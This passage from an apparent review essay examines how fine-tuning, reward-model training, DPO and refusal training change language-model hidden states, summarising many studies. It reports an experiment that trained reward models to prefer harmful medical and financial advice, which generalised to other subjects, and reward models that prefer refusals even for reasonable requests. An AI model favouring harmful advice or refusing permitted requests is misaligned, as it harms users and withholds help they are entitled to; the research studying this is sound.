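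Fine-tuning made the regions more uniform in their human labels, though least so for the disputed tweets. Offensive tweets still occupied several separate regions afterwards. The regions were much more uniform in the model's predicted labels than in the human labels. Even for disputed tweets, about 98 per cent of regions were at least 90 per cent uniform in their predicted labels, while only about 32 per cent were that uniform in their human labels. In the map of disputed tweets that Rair and colleagues describe, only one region changed gradually from non-offensive to offensive.

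This is roughly what a boundary effect should look like, since stretching would leave few tweets in the middle. However, the 98 per cent figure is limited evidence of stretching, because the model computes its prediction from the same hidden state that Mapper groups. Tweets with similar hidden states will usually get the same prediction even without stretching. Mapper also records which groups are connected but not how far apart they are, so a narrow gap and a wide one can look the same. To demonstrate a boundary effect, we would need to compare the distances between borderline tweets before and after fine-tuning.

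### Do newer models agree?

Studies of newer models also find, as Zhou and Srikumar did, that classes tend to separate when a model trains on labels for them. The findings are much less consistent for distinctions the labels did not cover.

*FDLLM* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned to identify which other language model had written a text. After one epoch of LoRA fine-tuning, texts by the same model lay closer together and were easier to separate from the rest. The evidence is mostly visual, and the effect was stronger in one of the two models compared.

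*Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (Zhu, Duan and Li, 2026) gives a better idea of how much structure was there before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues trained the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Embedding, a model that turns a text into a single vector, to identify which of 28 Reddit communities a post came from. Seventeen communities concerned mental health, and the rest covered subjects such as jokes and legal advice. Two annotators had separately decided which of 14 symptoms characterized each community, which provided an independent measure of how closely related the communities were.

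Before fine-tuning, the distances between the mental-health communities already had rank correlations with the symptom measure of 0.54 in the smaller model and 0.63 in the larger. Fine-tuning raised these to 0.71 and 0.76. The training labels named the communities but gave no information about symptoms, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened relationships that the models had already learned or could find in the posts. Similar subject matter explains part of the correlation. Across all 28 communities, the correlation in the smaller fine-tuned model dropped from 0.76 to 0.47 when Zhu and colleagues controlled for the topics of the posts.

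A rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, so these figures can't show whether the communities moved apart. Zhu and colleagues say that fine-tuning mostly reduced confusion between unrelated communities rather than separating all of them equally. That is plausible, but their supporting figures come from a simulation with six artificial categories.

Other recent work examines distinctions that the training may not have targeted, and here the results vary:

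- *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small share of the weights did not necessarily make correct and incorrect answers easier to separate with a linear probe, even when it made false answers easier to detect by other means.
- *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. It uses the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when items lie closer to their own class than to the nearest other class. The score for emotions rose from 0.044 to 0.091 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but fell from 0.089 to 0.038 in a Gemma model with 9 billion. All four scores are low.
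- *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found fewer clusters after general fine-tuning, as in BERT, but the items in each cluster spread out in more directions. Simple shrinkage within clusters would not produce that.

Fine-tuning can also change hidden states substantially even when their cosine similarity to the originals stays high. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the cosine similarity between hidden states before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96. However, a hidden state of length 50 can move by 14 and still have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its old position, and a much smaller move in the right direction can change the model's output a great deal.

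The same study passed the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Measured by these features, the similarity fell as low as 0.56 after training on MultiNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A feature can switch on or off when a state crosses a threshold, so this drop may come from small movements in the hidden states rather than a large change. Neither number measures whether the classes moved apart.

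### A boundary at 10

A language model can also have a boundary that nobody trained it to draw. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for one between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a second digit. The experiment used six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Five were instruction-tuned (Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi), and the sixth was the base version of the same Llama model. Cacioli published the predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data.

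The models read the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed". Cacioli averaged the hidden states for each number over four sentences and measured the cosine distance between every two numbers. Earlier work had found that language models space numbers roughly by their logarithms, so that 4 and 8 are about as far apart as 8 and 16. The question was whether pairs on opposite sides of 10 were further apart than this would predict. Cacioli therefore compared the logarithmic rule with one that adds a constant for such pairs:

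d(x, y) = |log x − log y| + B,

where B is 1 if x and y lie on opposite sides of the boundary and 0 if they do not.

The second rule matched the measured distances better in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. Cacioli repeated the test at 100, where numbers gain a third digit, and at 15 and 150, where nothing changes. Another test used temperatures from −20 to 100 °C, with a boundary at about 22 °C, where "cold" gives way to "hot". The table gives the average change in rank correlation when the rule included the extra distance, and positive numbers favour a boundary:

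| Possible boundary | Change in correlation across the six models |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| 15 (control) | negative in every model |
| 100 | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| 150 (control) | +0.012 to +0.042 |
| Cold and hot | −0.069 to −0.009 |

A simpler measure gave the same result. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers, while the step at 15 was about normal length. The controls make the boundary effect convincing, although the small positive values at 150 suggest that the control there was imperfect.

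The base Llama model already had the boundary before instruction tuning. The extra distance improved the correlation by 0.032 in the base model and by 0.023 in the instruction-tuned one, and the step from 9 to 10 was 1.7 and 1.6 times the average, respectively. A model could also have the boundary without being able to name the categories. When Cacioli asked the instruction-tuned models whether numbers had one digit or two, only Gemma and Qwen changed their answer at or near 10.

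The boundary had some connection with behaviour. When asked which of two numbers was larger, five of the six models showed a stronger preference for one answer over the other if the numbers were on opposite sides of 10 than if they were equally far apart on the same side. But the layers where the boundary was clearest may not be the ones that matter most for behaviour. Cacioli pushed the hidden states of the instruction-tuned Llama model along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the model's confidence by 0.62 at layer 5, but by only 0.02 at layer 16, where the boundary was much clearer.

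The temperature result is harder to interpret. Cacioli takes it as strong evidence that knowing the words "hot" and "cold" is not enough to create a boundary. However, the rule being tested includes a very large jump. With B set to 1, it puts 9 and 10 about 1.1 apart (in natural logarithms), but 4 and 9 only 0.8 apart. The result makes a large jump at 22 °C unlikely, but the data could contain a small one and still fit this rule worse than a rule with no jump. The temperatures also included negative numbers and numbers with one, two and three digits, so jumps elsewhere in the range may have hidden one at 22 °C. And, as Cacioli acknowledges, people don't agree on exactly where cold ends and hot begins.

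### Boundaries made by format and boundaries made by learning

Cacioli attributes the jumps at 10 and 100 mainly to the format of the input. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and many read "8" and "9" as one token each but "10" as two. A network could therefore have a boundary between 9 and 10 before it learned anything.

A learned boundary depends on training. It may come from labels, as in acquired distinctiveness, but a language model can also learn one from ordinary text during pretraining. These possibilities predict different results when researchers compare several versions of the same network:

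| Source of the boundary | Random weights | Base model | Fine-tuned on unrelated labels | Fine-tuned on these labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input format | present | present | present | present |
| Pretraining text | absent | present | present | present |
| Training labels | absent | absent | absent | present |

The table is simplified, since later training can weaken a boundary or strengthen it, as part-of-speech training did with prepositions. But it shows why examining only the fine-tuned model is not enough. Someone who fine-tuned a model to label numbers as "below 10" or "10 and above" would find a sharp boundary at 10 afterwards, even if the labels had not changed the hidden states.

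Cacioli's comparison of the two Llama models makes instruction tuning an unlikely source of the boundary between 9 and 10, but it doesn't separate the effect of format from that of pretraining. Two findings suggest that format is not the whole explanation. First, the Llama models read both "9" and "10" as single tokens, which are arbitrary codes that carry no information about the number of digits. The models must therefore have learned from text that 9 and 10 differ in some special way, perhaps because many writers spell out "nine" but use figures for 10. Second, the jump was absent from the earliest layers of all six models, where a pure effect of format should be easiest to see. Cacioli accepts that the models acquire the boundary from the statistics of digits in their pretraining text. It is therefore safer to say that the boundary formed without labels than to say that format produced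 it. Testing a network with random weights would help to settle how much format contributes.

An experiment with invented words suggests that the numerals themselves play a role. Cacioli replaced the numbers with words such as "glorp" and "blicket". No boundary appeared when the models were given no information about the words' order. When the text first gave the order, the models arranged the words accordingly, but the improvement from adding a boundary was at most 0.017. Information about order is evidently not enough to produce a jump as large as the one at 10 or 100.

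The problem extends beyond numbers. If the toxic comments in a dataset contain more capital letters or unusual spellings than the harmless ones, the tokenizer will also split them differently. A base model may then separate the two classes partly because of how people typed the comments. The control boundary needs to include such differences in format as well as style.

### Pairs that start out similar

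The evidence so far suggests that different labels push items apart and shared labels draw them together. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, found that the direction of change can also depend on how similar the items were initially.

Kolling and colleagues showed six base models a sequence in which two tokens alternated many times (x, y, x, y and so on). The models learned to predict y after x with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. Their weights stayed fixed, so they learned this only from the sequence itself. The researchers chose token pairs with initial cosine similarities from 0.1 to 0.95, and compared how similar the two tokens' last-layer hidden states were at the start and after many repetitions.

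While accuracy was still rising, pairs that had started with low or moderate similarity became more alike. Once accuracy had levelled off, pairs with an initial similarity between 0.55 and 0.75 had become less alike than at the start. Pairs that started out less similar than this were still more alike than at the start, and very similar pairs had hardly changed. Wammes and colleagues found a similar result in people. After people had repeatedly seen pairs of pictures, moderately similar pictures produced less similar activity than before in one part of the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory.

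Competition from other tokens also affected how the pairs moved. For each pair, Kolling and colleagues put other tokens after x and measured how closely the resulting hidden states resembled the one for y. When y had many close rivals, the pair moved further apart, or at least moved together less. Very similar pairs, which had hardly changed on average, moved apart when y had many rivals and stayed about the same when it had few.

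A language model uses its last hidden state to predict the next token. In this sequence, the state at x has to predict y, and the state at y has to predict x. The two tokens therefore call for different responses, so it makes sense that similar pairs separated, even though acquired equivalence might lead one to expect all tokens that always occur together to become more alike. It is less clear why dissimilar pairs moved together. Both hidden states may have acquired a common component, such as a signal that the text was repeating, which would usually narrow the angle between them without changing the distance. Kolling and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest instead that dissimilar tokens can move closer together without much risk that the model will confuse them.

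Learning from repetition within a text differs from fine-tuning, so labels may not produce the same pattern. But the experiment suggests how studies of fine-tuning could miss an effect. Suppose the similarity of some pairs with different labels falls from 0.65 to 0.55, while that of an equal number of such pairs rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The average similarity doesn't change, although the pairs that were hardest to tell apart have become less similar. Researchers can avoid this mistake by grouping pairs by their similarity in the base model and reporting the change for each group.

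## Do reward models separate what people prefer from what they reject?

A preference label applies to a pair of responses, not to a single item as in the fine-tuning experiments described above. In the most direct measurement so far, two reward models came to represent sound and harmful advice more alike, even when the new training labels had nothing to do with harm. The mathematics of the loss supports a version of the opposite expectation, that a reward model's hidden states for chosen and rejected responses move apart as it learns.

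### How the loss moves two responses

A reward model usually computes its score from one hidden state, h. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this is often the state at the token that marks the end of the response. The score is r = w·h, where the scoring vector w is a list of weights.

Let d be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(d), and its slope with respect to d is −[1 − σ(d)]. If the two hidden states could move freely, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η would change them by

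change in h_chosen = +η [1 − σ(d)] w

change in h_rejected = −η [1 − σ(d)] w.

The two states move only along w, in opposite directions. The factor 1 − σ(d) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. It is close to 1 when the rejected response scores much higher, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and about 0.007 when the chosen response leads by 5.

Suppose the first coordinate of h encodes the accuracy of a piece of advice and the second its style, and that w is (0.5, 0), so only accuracy affects the score. The chosen response is at (2, 3) and the rejected one at (1, 7). Their scores are 1.0 and 0.5, so d is 0.5 and 1 − σ(d) is 0.38. With η = 1, the chosen response moves to (2.19, 3) and the rejected one to (0.81, 7). The gap in accuracy grows by 38 per cent, from 1 to 1.38, while the gap in style stays at 4. The straight-line distance between the responses grows by less than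 3 per cent, from 4.12 to 4.23, so a researcher who measured only that distance could easily miss the change.

The same step can also bring two responses together. If people had preferred the response at (1, 7), its accuracy coordinate would rise from 1 and the other response's would fall from 2. The coordinates would meet between 1 and 2 before moving apart, with the preferred response now higher.

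In practice, the hidden states cannot move freely, because training changes weights that all responses share. Training also changes w, by η [1 − σ(d)] (h_chosen − h_rejected). In the original example, this adds (0.38, −1.51) to w, which makes the score depend more on style than on accuracy. Only pairs in which style and preference don't go together can correct this.

### A ranking without a boundary

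Suppose people prefer response C to B and B to A, and all three start with the same score. The comparison with A pushes B up along w, and the comparison with C pushes it down by the same amount. B stays in place while C rises and A falls, so the responses spread out along a line with no fixed boundary.

Some sets of preferences cannot be represented by giving each response a single score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses whose preferences form a loop: the first is preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Scores that matched these preferences would make all three differences around the loop positive, but the differences always add up to zero. Combining the judgements of people who disagree can produce such loops.

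The gradient therefore supports the prediction of global stretching, but only along the score direction, because it puts no direct pressure on other differences. This is an inference from the loss, not an experimental result. The gradient pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, which is the closest it comes to a boundary effect, but such pairs can occur anywhere on the scale.

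The comparisons in a dataset may all favour the same kind of response. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The models trained only on harmlessness preferred the refusal 98.7 per cent of the time on a test of requests that a model should refuse, but preferred the answer only 5.8 per cent of the time on requests that a model should answer. They had learned to score refusals highly, whatever the request. This looks like a preference along one direction rather than a boundary between safe and unsafe requests.

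Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gave scores closer to zero than models trained on only one kind, even for pairs they ranked correctly. This would be expected if the two kinds of comparison often push a model in opposite directions. Nearly half of the neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova associated with helpfulness or harmlessness were associated with both. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons into a model trained on both kinds, its behaviour shifted in one direction if the activity came from a helpful-only model and in the opposite direction if it came from a harmless-only model.

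### Similar pairs get weaker updates

The effect of a comparison also depends on how far apart the two responses already are. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that, if the network responds smoothly to changes in its weights,

size of the update ≤ k [1 − σ(d)] ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖,

where k depends on the network and the length of w. When two responses have nearly the same hidden state, almost any change to the shared weights that raises one score also raises the other. The two pushes then nearly cancel out.

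Xie and colleagues checked this by grouping pairs with nearly the same d. Within each group, pairs that were further apart still produced larger updates. A refusal and a harmful answer tend to be far apart, while two nearly identical programs tend to be close together, even if one contains a fatal mistake. In one of their examples, two programs were meant to find the largest prime factor of a number, but one tested the wrong variable, and the ordinary reward model ranked the pair wrongly.

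When pairs that were close together got more weight and pairs that were far apart got less, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 65.3 to 70.5 per cent, averaged over five training runs. Accuracy on safety pairs hardly changed. Ordinary reward training therefore seems to teach the least about the pairs that are hardest for the model to tell apart, where acquired distinctiveness would be most useful.

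Some evidence suggests that ordinary reward training stretches representations. Xie and colleagues found that the average distance between chosen and rejected responses shifted substantially during training, and they describe its growth as a possible problem. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Bradley–Terry training makes the lengths of hidden states excessively unequal, which they argue makes the models generalize worse to new inputs. For a given direction, a longer hidden state gets a more extreme score, so training can spread out the scores by spreading out the lengths.

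But this is weak evidence for acquired distinctiveness, because changes in length or average distance may reflect a change of scale that affects all responses.

### Good rankings from unchanged representations

Like other networks, a reward model can learn its task without any change in its hidden states. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, analysed a model in which only the scoring vector learns. After one step of training on a pair, the score of a new response changes by

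change in score = η [1 − σ(d)] h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected).

In the example about accuracy and style, the difference between the two states was (1, −4). A new response at (5, 1) would gain reward, because 5 × 1 − 1 × 4 = 1, while one at (2, 1) would lose reward, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2. How well the reward model generalizes therefore depends on how the underlying language model already represents responses. Razin and colleagues note that reward models with frozen hidden states have performed competitively.

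They compared this design with an "implicit" reward model, the kind that DPO trains. It has no scoring vector. Its score for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the model's probability for the response, π_ref is the probability under the frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the researchers rephrased the responses, the ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time.

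An accuracy of 2 per cent is much worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that reversed their ranking of the paraphrases. Making one way of agreeing more likely can make other ways less likely, because a language model's probabilities for the next word must add up to 1. The ordinary reward models avoided this reversal because their hidden states already represented the paraphrases similarly.

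The difference was less extreme in more realistic tests. Razin and colleagues trained six language models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on general conversations. The ordinary reward models did better on paraphrased and translated responses. On mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds, the implicit models did as well or better.

### Reading preferences from hidden states

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, asked which kinds of preference one can recover from a reward model's final hidden state. They froze the reward models and trained a linear classifier for each of six properties, including harmlessness, helpfulness and correctness. For a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier identified harmless responses with 90.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. Preference training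 probably made harmlessness easier to read in this case. (One sentence in the paper describes the comparison models as trained on preferences too, which would make the comparison less clean.)

Some reward models seemed to show the opposite. The classifier for UltraRM-13B reached only 54.5 per cent on harmlessness, against 78.1 per cent for a Llama 2 chat model of the same size. A much smaller reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, also scored exactly 54.5 per cent, and five reward models scored exactly 90.9 per cent on complexity. The most likely explanation for these identical scores is that some classifiers learned nothing and gave every response the most common label, so UltraRM-13B's low score doesn't establish that training erased the information. Many scores on the other properties are close to such repeated values, so harmlessness is the only property with a clear gain.

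Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons and used each to tune a language model. The tuned models did better on a property when the classifier could predict it more accurately from the reward model, with correlations above 0.8. However, more training data may have improved both the classifier's accuracy and the tuned models. As with any probe, the classifier's accuracy also can't show whether harmless and harmful responses moved apart.

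### Sound and harmful advice became more alike

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, measured hidden states before and after further reward training. They started with two public Skywork-Reward-V2 models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which had each already been trained on 26 million preference pairs.

Puri and Prakash tested whether training a reward model to prefer harmful advice on one subject would make it prefer harmful advice on others. They generated 1,000 medical questions, each with one sound and one harmful answer, and marked the harmful answer as chosen. In one example, a parent asks about a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound answer says a doctor should see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to hospital. A second set had 1,000 pairs of answers giving financial advice. The control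 set had 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as chosen.

They fine-tuned a copy of each reward model on each set, using LoRA for the hidden layers and training the scoring vector in full. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs of sound and harmful answers covering eight subjects. A different language model wrote these pairs, so the reward models couldn't succeed by recognizing the style of the training data. The table shows the angle between the last-layer states for the two answers, either at the final token, where the model computes the score, or averaged over all the tokens of the answer. It also shows how often the model gave the harmful answer the higher score.

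| Measure | Before | Politeness rewarded | Harmful medical advice rewarded | Harmful financial advice rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: angle at the scored token | 27.6° | 4.0° | 3.5° | 4.0° |
| Llama: angle averaged over the answer | 28.9° | 23.9° | 22.3° | 22.5° |
| Llama: harmful answer preferred | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Qwen: angle at the scored token | 31.3° | 8.0° | 11.8° | 11.7° |
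| Qwen: angle averaged over the answer | 17.9° | 13.2° | 11.2° | 13.1° |
| Qwen: harmful answer preferred | 0% | 7.3% | 91.5% | 95.7% |

Training on harmful advice reversed the models' preferences, including on subjects the training had not covered. In every case, it also made the two kinds of answer much more alike at the scored token, shrinking the angle between them. Training on politeness shrank the angle about as much but left most of the rankings correct. The angle also shrank sharply when Puri and Prakash trained all the weights of the Llama model, so LoRA was not the cause.

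The reversal came from a small rotation of the hidden states relative to the scoring vector. The score equals the length of the scoring vector w, times the length of the hidden state h, times the cosine of the angle between them. In the original Llama model, the average sound answer was at 77.9° to w and the average harmful one at 92.8°. Since w is about 0.99 long and the hidden states about 145, the average scores were about +30 and −7. After politeness training, the angles were 89.9° and 91.1°, and the scores were about 0 and −3. After medical training, the angles were 90.0° and 89.0°, so the harmful answers scored about 2.6 higher than the sound ones. The scoring vector turned by less than half a degree, and the hidden states kept almost the same length.

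Both models began to treat the two answers more alike before their preferences reversed. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference between the two answers' angles to w had shrunk by about 70 per cent in the Llama model and 60 per cent in the Qwen model, but both still preferred the sound answer in more than 90 per cent of pairs.

The size of the collapse depends on the measure. After politeness training, the Llama model's average lead for sound answers fell by 92 per cent, from 37.1 to 3.0. But the standard deviation of that lead also fell, from 13.3 to 2.3, so the lead measured in standard deviations fell by about half, from 2.8 to 1.3. This second measure is closer to d′, and it fits better with the model still ranking over 90 per cent of the pairs correctly.

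The models also kept most of their general ability. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the Llama model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after financial training and to 78.5 after medical training. The spread of the scores it assigned shrank by a factor of three to six. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little sign of the change in the model's hidden states.

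### What made the angle shrink?

Acquired equivalence on an irrelevant dimension, for which there is some evidence in people, could explain the politeness result, but not why the angle shrank just as much in the Llama model when harm determined the label. In the politeness training, both answers in each pair were sound, so the difference between sound and harmful advice didn't affect the label. The model might have learned to ignore that difference, much as BERT drew different kinds of preposition together when it learned parts of speech.

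It is also unclear what happened to politeness, which the control labels did depend on, because Puri and Prakash measured angles only between sound and harmful answers, not between more and less polite ones. If the angle for politeness had grown while the angle for harm shrank, that would have been good evidence for the analogy with animals and people. If both had shrunk, the labels would probably have had little to do with the change.

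When training rewards harm, the angle could also shrink because the model is reversing its earlier preference. The sound answers initially led by 37 points. To reverse the ranking, training had to bring the two scores together and then move them apart in the opposite order, as in the example of the two pieces of advice. Once the harmful answer leads by 2.6, 1 − σ(d) is only about 0.07, so training does little to widen the gap further. This explanation fits the sequence that Puri and Prakash observed, but it can't explain the politeness result, because the politeness labels did not reverse any preference between sound and harmful advice.

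However, the control was not perfectly neutral, because the politer answers were 29 per cent longer, contained more hedges, and tended to be less specific. Puri and Prakash suggest that this may explain why politeness training increased the preference for harmful answers to 9.5 per cent, since their harmful answers were also more reassuring. Training all the weights raised that figure to 19.4 per cent. The control may therefore have pushed the model slightly towards harmful answers, but this effect seems too small to explain how complete the collapse was in the harmful runs.

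A reversal along w also leaves much of the change unexplained. By a rough calculation from the published angles, lengths and scores, the two answers in a pair were originally about 70 units apart in the Llama model, with about 40 along w and 58 in other directions (combined by Pythagoras's theorem). After politeness training they were about 10 units apart, with about 4 along w and 9 in other directions. Most of the difference in those other directions disappeared, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not directly act on them.

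This suggests that brief fine-tuning can bring a model's extreme scores closer together without teaching it the new preference. If a model's scores for each pair differ by 4 and new labels contradict half of its rankings, its average loss is about 2.0. Giving every response the same score would reduce the loss to 0.69. In the Llama and Qwen models, the scoring vector and the lengths of the hidden states barely changed, so the scores could move closer together only if the hidden states came to form similar angles with the scoring vector. That could happen if the final token's hidden state depended less on what the answer says.

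Several results fit this explanation, which applies to all the training sets. The change began within ten steps. The angles shrank much less when Puri and Prakash averaged over the whole answer, so the models still represented most of the difference elsewhere. In the Llama model, answers to different questions also became more alike. The typical angle between a sound answer and the average sound answer fell from about 8° to 2° after politeness training. In the Qwen model trained on medical harm, however, that angle fell only from about 14° to 12°, while the angle within pairs fell from 31° to 12°. In that model, at least, the change was more specific to the difference between sound and harmful advice.

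Another possible cause is a term that Puri and Prakash added to the loss to keep scores centred on zero. They give its weight as 0.01 but don't discuss its effect on the angles. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which describes a widely used training library, the equivalent term penalizes the square of the sum of the two scores:

penalty = 0.01 (r_chosen + r_rejected)².

If both answers in a politeness pair initially scored about 30, as the sound test answers did, this penalty would be 36. It would push each score down with a strength of 1.2, while the Bradley–Terry loss never pushes with a strength above 1. The Bradley–Terry loss also gives no reason to expect the sound answers' scores to end up very close to zero after politeness training, as they did. Lowering all scores equally could have satisfied the penalty, so the penalty alone does not explain why the gap closed. But it added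 strong pressure to change the scores quickly, and repeating the experiment without it would be a simple way to test its effect.

The most likely explanation is therefore a general effect of this kind of fine-tuning, perhaps strengthened by the centring term. The reversal probably added to this effect when training rewarded harm. The evidence is thin because almost every result comes from a single training run and both reward models came from the same developer. Puri and Prakash acknowledge that they have not shown that the reversal requires the collapse, or that a policy trained with such a reward model would become harmful. The stability of the scoring vector may depend on their low learning rate and short training.

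The experiment cannot show what the original reward training did, because it began with models that had already learned from millions of comparisons and already separated sound from harmful advice by about 30°. The original training could have stretched this separation even though it later collapsed.

### DPO widened the angle

Puri and Prakash also fine-tuned the two language models the reward models were built from, using the same harmful pairs. They used two methods, DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to write the chosen answers without showing it the rejected ones. They measured preference by which answer the model assigned a higher probability, after adjusting for length.

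| Model and training | Angle before | Angle after | Harmful answer preferred before | Harmful answer preferred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 19.0° | 51.0–56.4° | 24.8% | 66.8–71.2% |
| Llama, SFT | 19.0° | 8–9° | 24.8% | 54.2–56.1% |
| Qwen, DPO | 18.9° | 25.5–26.8° | 22.5% | 30.0–30.9% |
| Qwen, SFT | 18.9° | 16.8–18.3° | 22.5% | 46.3–47.4% |

The DPO results look much more like acquired distinctiveness. The two kinds of answer had different labels, and they moved apart. SFT trained the same models on the same chosen answers, but without contrasting them with rejected ones. Under SFT, the angle did not grow in either model, and in Llama it fell by more than half. Learning from the contrast between answers may therefore have widened the angle under DPO.

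Three differences between DPO and reward-model training could help explain why the reward models responded so differently to the same contrast, even though the two methods use almost the same loss. In DPO, every response starts with a score of zero because the model is still identical to its frozen copy, so there is no earlier lead to reverse. The reward models started with sound answers 37 points ahead in one case and 21 in the other. DPO also sums its score over every token in the answer, whereas the reward models compute theirs from the final hidden state. Finally, the DPO loss, as Puri and Prakash give it, has no centring term.

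They conclude that DPO reversed the models' preferences without bringing the answers together. That conclusion holds for Llama, but Qwen still preferred the sound answer in about 70 per cent of pairs after DPO. They also report no DPO run on the politeness pairs, so it is hard to tell whether the angle widened because the labels depended on harm or would have widened with any DPO training.

The starting angles don't show whether ordinary reward training separates what people prefer from what they reject, because Puri and Prakash do not say whether they measured the language models at the final token or averaged over the answer. If they used the final token, the angle increased from language model to reward model, from 19.0° to 27.6° for Llama and from 18.9° to 31.3° for Qwen, which would suggest that reward training had moved sound and harmful advice apart. If they averaged over the answer,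 the angle still increased for Llama, from 19.0° to 28.9°, but decreased slightly for Qwen, from 18.9° to 17.9°.

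## Do RLHF and DPO sharpen the boundary between what a model should and should not answer?

A preference pair only ranks two responses, but training a model to refuse harmful requests teaches it to treat two kinds of prompt differently. If preference training produces acquired distinctiveness anywhere, it should do so in refusal training. Tuning on refusals usually moves harmful and harmless prompts further apart in a model's hidden states. However, the base models tested so far already separated the two fairly well, and much of the added distance may come from the model preparing a different response rather than recognizing harmful prompts better.

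### From ranking responses to classifying prompts

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect the separation. Let D⁺ be the distribution of prompts paired with their chosen responses, and D⁻ the distribution of prompts paired with their rejected ones. A divergence measures how different two distributions are. Total variation, for example, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a pair is equally likely to come from D⁺ or D⁻, the best possible accuracy in guessing which it came from is (1 + total variation) / 2. With a total variation of 0.9, the best guesser would be right 95 per cent of the time.

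For a large family of divergences, one can estimate the value by searching for a good scoring function T:

D_f(D⁺‖D⁻) = max over T of { average of T over D⁺ − average of f*(T) over D⁻ }.

T gives each prompt–response pair a score, and f* is a fixed function that depends on the chosen divergence. A poor T underestimates the divergence, and the best T gives its exact value. Preference training is a similar search for a score that is high for chosen responses and low for rejected ones. In DPO and related methods, this score comes from the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref).

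Haldar and colleagues work out which divergence each method estimates. KTO and BCO are relatives of DPO that learn from responses individually marked good or bad. KTO's loss corresponds to total variation and BCO's to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, both standard measures. DPO's loss corresponds to a divergence specific to DPO.

What a model must learn in order to tell D⁺ from D⁻ depends on the data. Haldar and colleagues compare ordinary preference data with "compliance–refusal" data, in which the right response to a harmless prompt is the wrong kind of response to a harmful one. In simplified form:

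| Prompt | Compliance–refusal: chosen | Compliance–refusal: rejected | Ordinary preferences: chosen | Ordinary preferences: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refusal | answer | refusal or safer answer | harmful answer |
| Harmless | answer | refusal | better answer | worse answer |

In compliance–refusal data, a refusal is as likely to be the rejected response as the chosen one, so a model can't rank a pair from the responses alone. It can't use the prompt alone either, because every prompt appears with both a chosen and a rejected response. It has to combine the two, which requires distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. With ordinary preference data, a model can do well without classifying the prompt if refusals are rarely the rejected response. It can score refusals highly and otherwise favour the more helpful answer. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only reward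 models, which preferred refusals even for reasonable requests, had learned something like this.

According to Paper Notes' summary of *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, the paper shows formally that a tuned model's responses reveal the prompt's safety label with probability above one half if the training method ends up favouring each response according to how much more common it is in D⁺ than in D⁻. This probability is at least as high with compliance–refusal data as with ordinary preference data. Haldar and colleagues did not rigorously prove that DPO favours responses in this way, according to the summary.

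The theorem is about which responses the model gives, so it doesn't determine how far the hidden states must move. A model whose hidden states already distinguish harmful prompts could satisfy it by learning a new way to read them, as in lazy training. It also matters where the hidden states are measured. Haldar and colleagues use the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the prompt, from which the model directly chooses the first word of its response. If that word is "Sorry" for harmful prompts and "Here" for harmless ones, the two hidden states have to differ, so some separation at this point is almost guaranteed, much as the output of any working classifier must change at its boundary.

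### What the distance measures

To put a number on the separation, Haldar and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much two clusters overlap. If p(z) and q(z) are the densities of harmful and harmless prompts at the point z, it is

D_B = −ln ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) dz.

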